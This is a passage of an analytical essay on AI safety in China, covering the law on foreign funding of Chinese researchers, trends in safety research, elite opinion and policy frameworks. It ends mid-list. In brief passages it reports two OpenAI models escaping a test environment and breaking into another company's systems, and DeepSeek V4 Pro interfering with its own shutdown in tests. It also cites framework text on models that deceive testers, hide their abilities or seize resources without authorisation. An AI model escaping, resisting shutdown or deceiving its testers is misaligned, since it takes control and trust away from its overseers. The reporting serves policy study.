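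The Overseas NGO Law, in force since January 1, 2017, covers foundations, think tanks and other non-profits from outside mainland China. Hong Kong counts as outside, so a foundation can't avoid the law by sending its money through a Hong Kong charity. The Ministry of Public Security and its local police departments handle the paperwork.

A foreign non-profit can operate in mainland China by registering a representative office or by having a Chinese partner file a temporary activity on its behalf. Article 9 bars an organisation that has done neither from working there, and from paying or commissioning anyone there to act for it, even indirectly. Article 32 forbids people in China to accept money from such an organisation. The police can confiscate the money and, in serious cases, impose up to ten days' detention on those responsible.

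Article 3 allows safety research as a subject because it includes science and technology among the permitted fields, but Article 5 forbids foreign non-profits to fund political or profit-making activities. A study of how neural networks store facts is easy to defend as science, much easier than a campaign for stricter AI laws would be. Lao Mein's plan falls somewhere between the two because its main purpose is to change policy.

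### How could a foundation pay five people in Beijing?

If a foreign foundation supported a team of five alignment researchers in Beijing for three years and paid each $60,000 a year, which is within Lao Mein's range for PhDs, salaries would come to $300,000 a year before computing costs.

The foundation could open a registered office. It must have operated abroad for at least two years, which rules out a new donor organisation. Before the police will consider its application, a Chinese government body in the relevant field must agree to sponsor it. The plan is most likely to fail at this step, because a science agency gains little by sponsoring an unfamiliar foreign foundation and would share the blame if something went wrong. Even with a sponsor, the foundation would have to submit an activity plan each year and file audited accounts. An office might be worthwhile for a donor with dozens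 of grants, but its staff could easily cost as much as this one team.

A temporary activity is simpler. The Chinese partner signs an agreement with the foundation, gets any approvals the project needs, and files the documents with the police at least 15 days before work starts. The money goes through the partner's bank account, and the partner has to keep separate books for it. Article 16 limits partners to state bodies, official mass organisations, public institutions and registered social organisations. If the five researchers have set themselves up as a company, they can't be the partner and will have to persuade an eligible organisation to take responsibility for them.

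A temporary activity can also last no longer than a year, so our foundation would need three filings for its three-year project. If we assume, for illustration, that each filing has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all three succeed is about 73 per cent. A strong researcher might refuse to leave a permanent job for a post with that much risk.

A grant to a university solves some of these problems. A public university can act as the Chinese partner and already has an office, computers and students, though the foundation would normally still need the filing. Article 53 leaves exchanges between Chinese and foreign universities or scientific institutes to other rules, so a university in Singapore could run a joint project with a laboratory in Beijing. But if the Singapore university simply passed on the foundation's money, officials might see this as the indirect funding that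 Article 9 forbids.

The five researchers lose their independence if the foundation goes through a university. They become the university's employees or students, and a professor decides what they work on. If the professor wants papers on image classifiers, the foundation may get a safety project in name only. This might still suit Lao Mein's purposes, since a university post brings the standing he wanted to buy.

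The foundation could instead pay under a contract, for example by ordering a report on reward hacking from the team's company and paying on delivery. This is legally the least clear route. Article 9 of the Overseas NGO Law covers commissioning as well as grants, so using a contract doesn't make a non-profit's project in China an ordinary purchase. A foreign AI company that bought the same report would fall outside that law, though it would have to consider tax, data and export rules. Customers also want something they can use soon, so contracts suit model evaluation better than open-ended research.

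The last option is to pay the researchers while they work abroad, for instance as visiting fellows in Singapore or Britain. This is legally the easiest route, because the law mainly governs activities inside mainland China. But the researchers may fail to get visas, or their Chinese employers may refuse them leave. If the fellowship goes well, they may take a job abroad and never return. That would still add five alignment researchers to the field, but it would not give Beijing the colleagues, students and advisers that Lao Mein hoped to create.

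A foundation that cared most about speed would probably choose a temporary activity with a university partner. None of the routes lets a foundation send money to a promising small team and leave it alone, as donors often do in the West.

### What foreign donors have supported

Foreign philanthropy has spent far more on understanding China than on employing researchers there. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, helped launch CSET in Washington in 2019 with $55 million. CSET studies technology and security in many countries, but is one of the main translators of Chinese AI policy. That $55 million would pay more than 900 researchers for a year at $60,000 each.

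Open Philanthropy's translation grants could bring ideas to Chinese readers, but they didn't create research posts. The money that Benjamin Todd oversaw for one China specialist didn't create any either.

The same pattern appears among small projects on Manifund, the crowdfunding site. ChinaTalk's *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI* asked donors to pay for journalism on subjects such as China's use of AI for authoritarian control, and for historical work on what policymakers can learn about escalation from the Cold War. These are reasonable things to fund, but most of the audience is outside China.

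*AI Safety Bridge in China Seed Funding*, another Manifund appeal, was more directly connected to the Chinese research community. The team included Sarah Sun, a former machine-learning engineer with two physics degrees from Oxford, who wrote a newsletter on Chinese AI. The team said it had already helped governance and technical teams in several countries. It wanted money in time for an opportunity in Singapore and warned that, if the money came late, it might have to wait years for another such chance. Well-qualified people were therefore seeking seed money to connect researchers, and even this work depended on a meeting outside the mainland.

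In November 2026 CMLKevin and Sun were also inviting donations or investment for their plan to audit training environments. Accepting either makes sense given the law, because an investor can put money into a company, while a foreign foundation has to deal with the police. But an investor, unlike a donor, usually wants a return.

This evidence does not rule out that a foreign foundation has paid for a laboratory in China. Some donors keep sensitive grants private, partly to protect the recipients. The public security ministry publishes lists of foreign non-profits' offices and temporary activities, which someone could search for AI projects. A grant missing from those lists would be either very well hidden or made outside the rules.

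### Did money cause the growth in research?

Concordia's monthly count of safety papers rose from an average of 6 in mid-2023 to 57 in April 2026. If new money for safety caused this growth, it should have arrived some months before the papers, because researchers need time to apply, hire people and do experiments.

| Source of money | When it began | Could it have caused the growth? |
|---|---|---|
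| General university and laboratory budgets | Before 2023 | Yes, in every period, if researchers changed topics |
| NSFC calls on adversarial attacks and data poisoning | 2022 or earlier | Partly, for work on robustness |
| NSFC call on value alignment | Between December 2023 and May 2024 | Too late for the first rise; possibly some of the later growth |
| City measures for large models | 2023 | Possibly, but the amounts are unknown |
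| Company safety teams | Some by 2023; ByteDance's new department in October 2026 | Partly; the new department came too late |
| Foreign grants | 2018 or earlier | Little directly; perhaps more through ideas and contacts |

The first rise is the most informative because monthly output more than doubled between mid-2023 and spring 2024, while Concordia could find no major state investment and Fu Jie was struggling to pay for his research. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had given every machine-learning group an important new kind of model to study. A professor with students and computers could start a project on jailbreaks within a week.

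Later growth is harder to explain. A group that won an alignment grant in 2024 could have published several papers by April 2026. But if safety received only about 5 million yuan from the three calls, the grants can't have paid for most of the increase. Larger programmes may have followed, or laboratories may have moved more of their own money into the subject.

Foreign money looks like a small direct cause of the increase from 6 to 57 papers a month, which is equivalent to about 610 more papers a year. If a full-time researcher leads two papers a year, a foreign donor who paid ten people would get 20 papers, or about 3 per cent of the increase. To account for half of it, foreign donors would need to pay roughly 150 researchers, at a cost of about $9 million a year in salaries alone. I would be surprised if that much money had reached China through police filings and university accounts without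 attracting notice. Two papers per researcher is my guess, and it could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the conclusion.

Donors may have had a larger indirect effect. A translated book or a lecture can lead a professor to change topics, and the university then pays for the new research. Concordia's 2022 lecture series was well timed to do this, although ChatGPT reached far more researchers soon afterwards. Foreign money can also support Chinese safety research through co-authors, since some papers have authors at universities such as Stanford and Princeton. If an American grant pays for a co-author's work, it helps fund a paper in Concordia's count without the money entering China.

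Lao Mein's first link therefore holds, but not in the form he proposed. Researchers needed salaries and computers, but general AI funding probably already covered these for most of them. Extra money for safety would matter more to people like Fu, who wanted to spend more time on the subject, and to independent groups that can't draw on a university's budget. A donor can't tell from the growth in papers how many such people there are.

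The papers' acknowledgements could provide better evidence, because Chinese researchers usually name their grants there, often with the grant number. Someone could go through the 57 papers from April 2026, record which ones credit the NSFC, a ministry, a company or a foreign foundation, and check when each grant began. This would take a few days and would show how many of the researchers had money for safety before they started and how many used money meant for something else.

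## What has changed the minds of China's scientific and political elite?

Several of China's most senior AI scientists were warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, before the country had a safety research community to persuade them. Foreign books and colleagues probably did more than domestic safety research to start their concern, and incidents involving American models probably helped bring it into the Communist Party's own press in 2026. Officials and company heads have changed their minds less, and most of those who speak publicly still seem to worry more about deepfakes, cyberattacks and falling behind the United States than about AGI.

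### The scientists who worried first

In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning professor at Nanjing University, wrote in the China Computer Federation's magazine that serious researchers should not touch "strong AI", another name for AGI, because of the danger to humanity. Huang Tiejun of Peking University published a different view the following month. Two leading Chinese computer scientists were already arguing about AGI in print when effective altruists were only starting to organise in China.

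Huang returned to the subject three years later with Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Lab. Theirs were the last two of seven names on an article in an engineering journal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, traced the danger to three sources:

- people can't explain how the models work
- algorithms and hardware are unreliable
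- a system might develop a consciousness of its own that people can't control

They proposed judging an AGI by its abilities, motives and behaviour, because a system might be able to shut down a power grid but have no reason to. They wanted scientists to make models interpretable and strictly limit the models' basic values during research. They wanted those who later deployed an AGI to select its motives and give it human values.

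Many of these ideas came from abroad. The paper based its summary of possible remedies on *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers in the United States. It also noted that people in China paid little attention to AGI safety, and advised policymakers to study the international debate.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded this early thinking about alignment through an advisory project on AI safety and technological independence. The money came from a state academy that wanted advice, and it went to people who already had standing. Gao had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, and both he and Huang sat on a committee that advised the government on AI strategy, so they didn't need a new research field to get a hearing.

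The article itself seems to have received little attention. The journal's website shows about 5,800 visits and no citations, though such counters often undercount.

### Signatures and private meetings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They risked little by signing, because the statement didn't commit anyone to a particular policy.

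Even so, it may have made the subject safer for others to raise. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, concludes that AI safety became a legitimate policy subject in China partly because prominent Chinese figures appeared in the statement and at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that November, though it remained less important than growth. A professor who mentioned human extinction to a ministry in 2022 might have sounded eccentric, but by the end of 2023 could point to a Tsinghua dean and to a summit that China had attended.

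Shortly before that summit, Zhang and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The dialogues are small meetings of Chinese and foreign experts, who usually sign a joint statement at the end.

| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, outside audits, and a third of AI research spending for safety |
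| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines", including no AI that copies or improves itself without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | Plans for a global AI emergency, and research on how countries could verify each other's promises |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Evidence of safety from developers before release, and red lines that others can verify |

Yao and Zhang gave the dialogues scientific weight. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, have also signed statements from the dialogues, and officials already know and trust them both. Their involvement matters because, as Singer and colleagues explain, policy ideas often reach Chinese leaders mainly through academics.

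We can't tell from the guest lists whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. People who accept an invitation to discuss an AI catastrophe are usually worried already, and Yao and Zhang helped to call the first meeting. But the meetings turned general concern into specific demands backed by well-known Chinese scholars, which less famous scholars could then repeat at lower risk. The term "red lines" later appeared in the safety framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, but it is so common in Chinese politics that this is weak evidence of the meetings' influence.

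### How the warning reached the Party press

Zeng Yi took the argument closer to the government. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led about 40 experts in releasing a report at the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. They wrote that fast-improving AI posed risks to international security "and even human survival". They also wanted countries to agree on emergency procedures, such as suspending risky experiments and halting the use of a model. However, the political leaders at the conference mostly talked about other things. AI Safety in China found that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

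Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in an essay covered in the same issue of AI Safety in China that the cabinet should have the legal power to suspend the development of extremely dangerous AI. He cited warnings from leading AI scientists that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. Lao Mein hoped that scientists would lead policy experts to make new proposals like this. Zhou's essay would support Lao Mein's theory much better if the scientists were Chinese alignment researchers than if they were, say, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

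Zeng went further in an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, saying it would be better to slow down a little and make safety solid than to rush and lead humanity into ruin. He also doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, would work on a superintelligence. He said developed countries with advanced technology had a special responsibility, which may have made his call for slower progress easier to print.

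On November 16, 2026, the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an article on the challenges of governing AI. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free from human constraint. He or she also warned that AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and could even threaten human survival. The article presented these risks as more alarming than deepfakes, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and military algorithms that escalate a conflict by mistake.

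Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the Party journal's sentence about human survival the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post adds that some readers may take the sentence as the journal's own view and not as a change in policy. Both readings can be right. The journal's editors would hardly print such a sentence if they expected the leadership to find it ridiculous, so the subject is now acceptable, though the leaders may or may not agree with the sentence.

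The rest of the article gives reasons for caution. Qing Yuan devotes one sentence to human survival and never calls for slower development. The author wants firm safety limits, early-warning systems and continued human control, but also room for industry to experiment. The author advises starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it postpones talks about the danger the author finds most alarming. The author also blames "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, which makes the article partly a complaint about the United States.

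Some Chinese readers translate the key phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely as "intelligence burst". In the technical sense, an intelligence explosion means AI improving itself faster and faster, whereas a burst could just mean rapid progress. The translation affects how we read the author's view of how AI might acquire unexpected goals, but it doesn't soften the remark about human survival.

Eleven days later, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the passage word for word on the journal's website, under the byline of a regular column, so an editorial slip is unlikely. But the second text is an extract from the first, so it isn't an independent endorsement. Neither byline includes an affiliation, and outsiders can't tell whether an alignment researcher, a diplomat or an editor who follows the news suggested the sentence.

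### What officials fear more

Chinese readers had seen similar warnings two months earlier. On September 10, the state-run *Global Times* reported that three researchers at Anthropic, a leading American AI company, feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report, translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026), ran under a headline about a "doomsday warning", so the censors evidently didn't object to the idea itself.

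Officials were less receptive when Americans concluded that AI development should slow down. The foreign ministry accused others of "fearmongering" that same month, and Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to hold China back. Most governments would be suspicious if a rival in the lead suggested that everybody slow down, so an official could hold that view and still fear losing control of AI.

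The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on September 13 about the dangers of AI. He considered AI an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power and to political stability, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026). In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke observed that Chen didn't mention human extinction. He worried most that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could upset social stability, and then about cyberattacks that steal sensitive data.

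A security minister would probably put the Party's survival first, so Chen's essay is better evidence of his ministry's priorities than of disbelief that humans could lose control of AI. An AI system that nobody can switch off would also threaten the Party's power, so the ministry could come to fear loss of control even without reading alignment research.

Confidence in the state is another reason for scepticism. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reporter Lily Kuo wrote that Silicon Valley's nightmare was an AI too advanced for humans to stop. Beijing, she wrote, might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible (*The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, The Straits Times, Singapore, 2026).

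Chinese authorities could probably carry out the first steps faster than most governments. But a blackout in China wouldn't stop copies of an open-weight model running on computers abroad, and cutting the power only works if somebody notices the problem in time.

The report's summary adds a cultural explanation: Chinese people see AI as part of nature rather than as a destructive force. This may help explain why doomsday warnings feel foreign to many people, but it can't explain why Yao, Zeng and Huang disagree with others of the same culture, or why a Party journal changed its language in 2026.

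CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has given the clearest account of why it ranks loss of control low. Its November 2025 report sorts risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China summarised the report's examples.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Relatively low | High | Medium |
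| AGI becomes self-aware or escapes control | Very high | Low in the near term | Medium to low |

CAICT's ranking depends heavily on how much weight likelihood gets. Suppose that loss of control has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening next year and would do a million times as much damage as a data leak that is certain to happen. Its expected damage would be 1,000 times the leak's. The ranking makes sense if the chance is far smaller, or if officials can do little about the problem yet. CAICT does recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

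CAICT also wrote its report before the incidents of summer 2026. It published a long report on AI safety every year from 2023 to 2025, so the next one will be a fair test of whether opinion inside the ministry has changed. If CAICT still rates loss of control as medium-to-low, the article in the Party journal will look more like an isolated warning.

### Companies that expect AGI but not superintelligence

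jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that their leaders expect AI as capable as people (AGI) but not artificial superintelligence far beyond them (ASI). If true, this would matter a good deal for safety, because managers who expect AI to be only as clever as a good engineer may think normal supervision is enough and not ask how anyone could supervise an AI cleverer than the whole company.

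Chinese AI companies have become more open about their ambitions. In a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Brian Tse of Concordia described a Chinese AI community that cared less about AGI timelines or self-improving AI than about practical applications. By 2026 the mood had changed. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript of a private meeting in May, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he was devoted to building AGI. A month later, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were pursuing self-improving AI to close the gap with Anthropic. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea".

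Many Chinese scientists want AI to improve itself but don't foresee superintelligence, even though self-improvement is how an intelligence explosion is supposed to begin. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab offers an explanation in an essay that Thompson quotes. She writes that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI developing slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion inside a data centre. Qian links both views to each country's resources, since China is short of advanced chips but strong in robotics. A robot that learns by handling objects can't learn much faster than the objects move, so a researcher who expects AGI to come this way will also expect time to correct mistakes.

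Others at Chinese companies think the problem is for someone else to solve. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. Even if Xu is right that Chinese AI is behind, it will catch up at some point, and sooner if developers follow his advice.

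Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, takes superhuman AI more seriously but still works to make AI more capable. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips, and expects AI to match or surpass him at this work within a year. In a blog post that went viral in September, translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice" but to join the arms race. He wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

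Liu's post counts against the hope that better information will slow Chinese developers down. He already accepts that AI may soon have superhuman abilities and calls the race self-destructive, but he lacks a reason to believe that others would stop if he did.

All this evidence comes from people prominent or lucky enough to attract attention. It would be more useful to ask a random sample of Chinese machine-learning researchers the same question every year, such as how likely people are to lose control of AI by 2040. This could also distinguish a change in what researchers believe from a change in what they feel free to say.

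### What could have changed their minds?

The influence of foreign ideas and colleagues best fits the timing of the early changes of mind. Huang and Gao's article drew on Bostrom, the 2023 statement came from San Francisco, and the dialogues brought Yao and Zhang together with Bengio and Russell. Fu Ying's foreign contacts go back further. In October 2019, Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre she helped found, began an unofficial dialogue on AI with the Washington-based Brookings Institution, and the two have held 14 rounds. But many senior Chinese scientists have foreign colleagues, and most of those scientists signed no statement. Foreign contact probably gave people who were open to concerns about AI safety the arguments and like-minded colleagues they needed to speak up.

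Better models are the most likely explanation for the burst of statements in 2023. OpenAI followed ChatGPT with GPT-4 that March, and Hinton and Bengio became much more outspoken at about the same time as their Chinese colleagues. Western scientists didn't change their minds because of a research community in China, so the shared timing suggests that both groups were reacting to the same models.

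Incidents may have done more to persuade political figures. CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* recounts how, in 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate. The escape fits the remark about models breaking free from human constraint, although Qing Yuan doesn't name any incident.

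Sheehan's view of Chinese leaders also suggests that incidents matter. He told Thompson that Americans treat every accident or breakthrough as a sign of whether AGI is close, while China's leaders look at new evidence without a conclusion about AGI already in mind. If he is right, a model breaking into a real company might impress them more than a theory about superintelligence would, though they could also see the break-in as an ordinary cybersecurity failure and respond with better firewalls.

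Diplomacy affects what officials find useful to say, whatever they believe. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed them mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, and they met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Party journal published its article. The timing doesn't show that the article was preparation for the summit, because the journal comes out twice a month and its 22nd issue of the year was due in mid-November anyway.

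Even if the Chinese government only wants to take part in international talks on AI, it has to send people who understand the subject, such as Fu, Xue or Yao. They come home with foreign contacts and more authority, so diplomacy can strengthen worried experts even if officials don't share their worry at first.

Rivalry with the United States mostly reduces concern about AI safety, because it makes American warnings look self-interested and gives people like Liu a reason to keep going. It can occasionally raise concern, because Chinese officials who want to criticise American companies have a strong reason to publicise an American model's escape, though that criticism becomes awkward when a Chinese model also escapes.

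### Where does a Chinese research community fit in?

Chinese alignment researchers can't have started this concern, because there were hardly any of them when Huang debated AGI in 2018, or even when Zhang and Zeng signed the extinction statement. Senior figures' concern may have helped to create the research community, since Huang and Zhang led institutions that could hire researchers and show students that the subject was respectable. Lao Mein had thought that such a community would be what made senior figures concerned.

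His third link therefore doesn't explain how the first senior scientists changed their minds. But most of the elite were not among those scientists, and a research community could still help persuade them. Lao Mein's story about the Saudi king, whose warning an American president would dismiss because no American expert shared it, describes 2026 fairly well. The foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down, but the Party's main newspaper printed Zeng's. Zeng was already respected before anybody thought of paying newcomers to do alignment research, so his example shows the value of a trusted Chinese voice but not the value of paying ten new researchers.

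Researchers can also produce evidence about Chinese models, which is harder to dismiss as an American obsession. The best example so far is Concordia's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Xu had wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose such risks. Within about two months, Concordia, a Beijing organisation, showed that this leading Chinese model would sometimes interfere with its own shutdown in tests. It isn't clear that Xu or any minister has read the report. CAICT still rated loss of control as a medium-to-low risk in late 2025, although Chinese groups were by then publishing dozens of safety papers a month.

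An AI safety research community may matter most after the press loses interest in the subject. Public alarm tends to fade after an incident, and diplomats can drop a subject once it stops being useful. If no model escapes in the next two years, editors will have little reason to write about human survival, but researchers with permanent jobs will still be testing each new Chinese model and training students to do the same.

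## Has expert concern reached Chinese policy?

In speeches, Party documents and technical guidance, Chinese leaders and regulators now mention the danger of losing control of AI. But the rules that companies must obey still deal mostly with content, labelling and user protection. Experts probably put the more alarming passages into the guidance, and in 2025 they gained their own institution, but incidents and diplomacy explain much of what followed.

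### What the leaders have adopted

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Party leadership sets plans for the next five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer and colleagues call this the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then. The leaders didn't say which risks they meant, but they listed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. An official in Jiangsu province interpreted the goal more broadly and called in People's Daily for research on "frontier safety technology". A plenum decision directs the bureaucracy but imposes no duties on companies. The public record doesn't show who suggested including the AI safety goal.

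The Politburo was more specific at its study session in April 2025. According to the official summary, AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and China should build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. This too is an instruction to officials and not a law, but in this case we know that the expert who briefed the members was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University.

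Three months later, Zheng said publicly that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports. He had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. If he told the Politburo the same thing, it would be the most direct known case of a scientist taking this warning to China's top leaders. But outsiders don't know what he said there, and he may have reached this view later.

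In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time in the event's nine years. He asked the authorities to monitor both the risks within AI systems and those arising from their use, and said AI should "always remain under human control". In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Triolo recalls a leading safety researcher joking that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

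Premier Li Qiang had said much the same at the 2025 conference. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by the policy scholar Xue Lan, had published ethical norms stating that AI should remain under human control. The change in 2026 was that the country's top leader said it, which gives every official a phrase that is safe to repeat.

Xi and Donald Trump agreed at two summits that year to hold talks about AI, but they did not agree to limit it. In May they agreed to start an official dialogue, the first since May 2024. That earlier round had led to an agreement that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Lee reports that in September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither side promised to slow down.

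A Chinese expert had proposed something like the incident channel. On May 12, the day before Trump arrived in China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security studies centre called for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow ones. But the White House announced the channel, so American officials may have had the idea first.

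### Three versions of one framework

The most detailed evidence comes from TC260, the standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Every September since 2024 it has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks, matches them with technical countermeasures and recommends policies. The framework's treatment of loss of control has changed with each version.

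| Version | Loss of control | Who organised the drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | TC260, with guidance from the CAC |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, with research institutes and companies |
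| 3.0 (2026) | AI already shows signs of improving itself, and some models have resisted shutdown or broken out of tests | TC260, which brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies |

In the first version, the drafters wrote only that they couldn't rule out such a future, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The second version contained practical measures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and to a rule that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. The drafters also worried that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and wanted developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training.

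Some of the countermeasures in version 2.0 were thin. For example, the drafters discussed at length how flaws in an open-weight model spread to every product built on it, but as a remedy they called only for better assessment of the problem.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as partly a present problem. One section covers models that obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. The preface says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and asks whether people will still be able to predict and control its direction. The framework also calls for research into agreed rules for catastrophic risks.

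The same document makes innovation the "first priority". It lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards. Both complaints suit China, which depends on foreign chips and publishes open-weight models.

None of the three versions is binding, so a company that ignored version 3.0 would break no law. But it might face questions from the CAC when it next needed approval for a chatbot. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that regulators can measure companies against version 3.0, in an interview carried by a Hangzhou news site (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)).

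The more important effect comes through standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and within about nine months some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The grades depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

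So the framework can lead to real obligations fairly quickly. However, China's 2022 rules on deepfakes had already required labels on synthetic media, so the first parts of the framework to take effect served a purpose that regulators had before it existed. The passages on loss of control have not come as close to creating obligations.

A lack of testing is one limit on what Chinese regulators can enforce. In the state media report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacks regular professional tests for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of safety guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a planned system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. An inspector can see whether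 a video has a label, but checking whether a model hides its abilities is an unsolved research problem, and regulators can't enforce a rule against hiding abilities until researchers find a dependable test.

China's AI regulator has also begun to raise severe risks. Concordia AI reported on September 10, 2026 that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. This warning creates no duties either. TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework four days after the report, so the warning and the framework are probably parts of one effort and shouldn't count as separate signs of concern.

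### How the experts got their institute

The creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the clearest case of experts getting something they had asked for. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Some of the Chinese scientists and policy scholars who followed the summit wanted a Chinese counterpart.

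Supporters of a Chinese AI safety institute had no obvious opportunity to advance the idea until the summer of 2024. That June, on a safety panel with the American physicist Max Tegmark at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea. A month later, the Communist Party's Third Plenum adopted the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system, which some observers took as a sign that the leadership might back an institute.

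Competing institutions followed. Shanghai's government set up an AI safety and governance laboratory with Shanghai AI Lab on July 8, and Beijing's set up a similar institute on September 3, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences came to lead the Beijing institute. Websites also appeared that claimed to represent a national institute. That September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement.

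The international network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not one of its ten members, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that this was at least partly because China had no official institute. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris.

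Its founders solved the rivalry by including almost everyone. DigiChina lists eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
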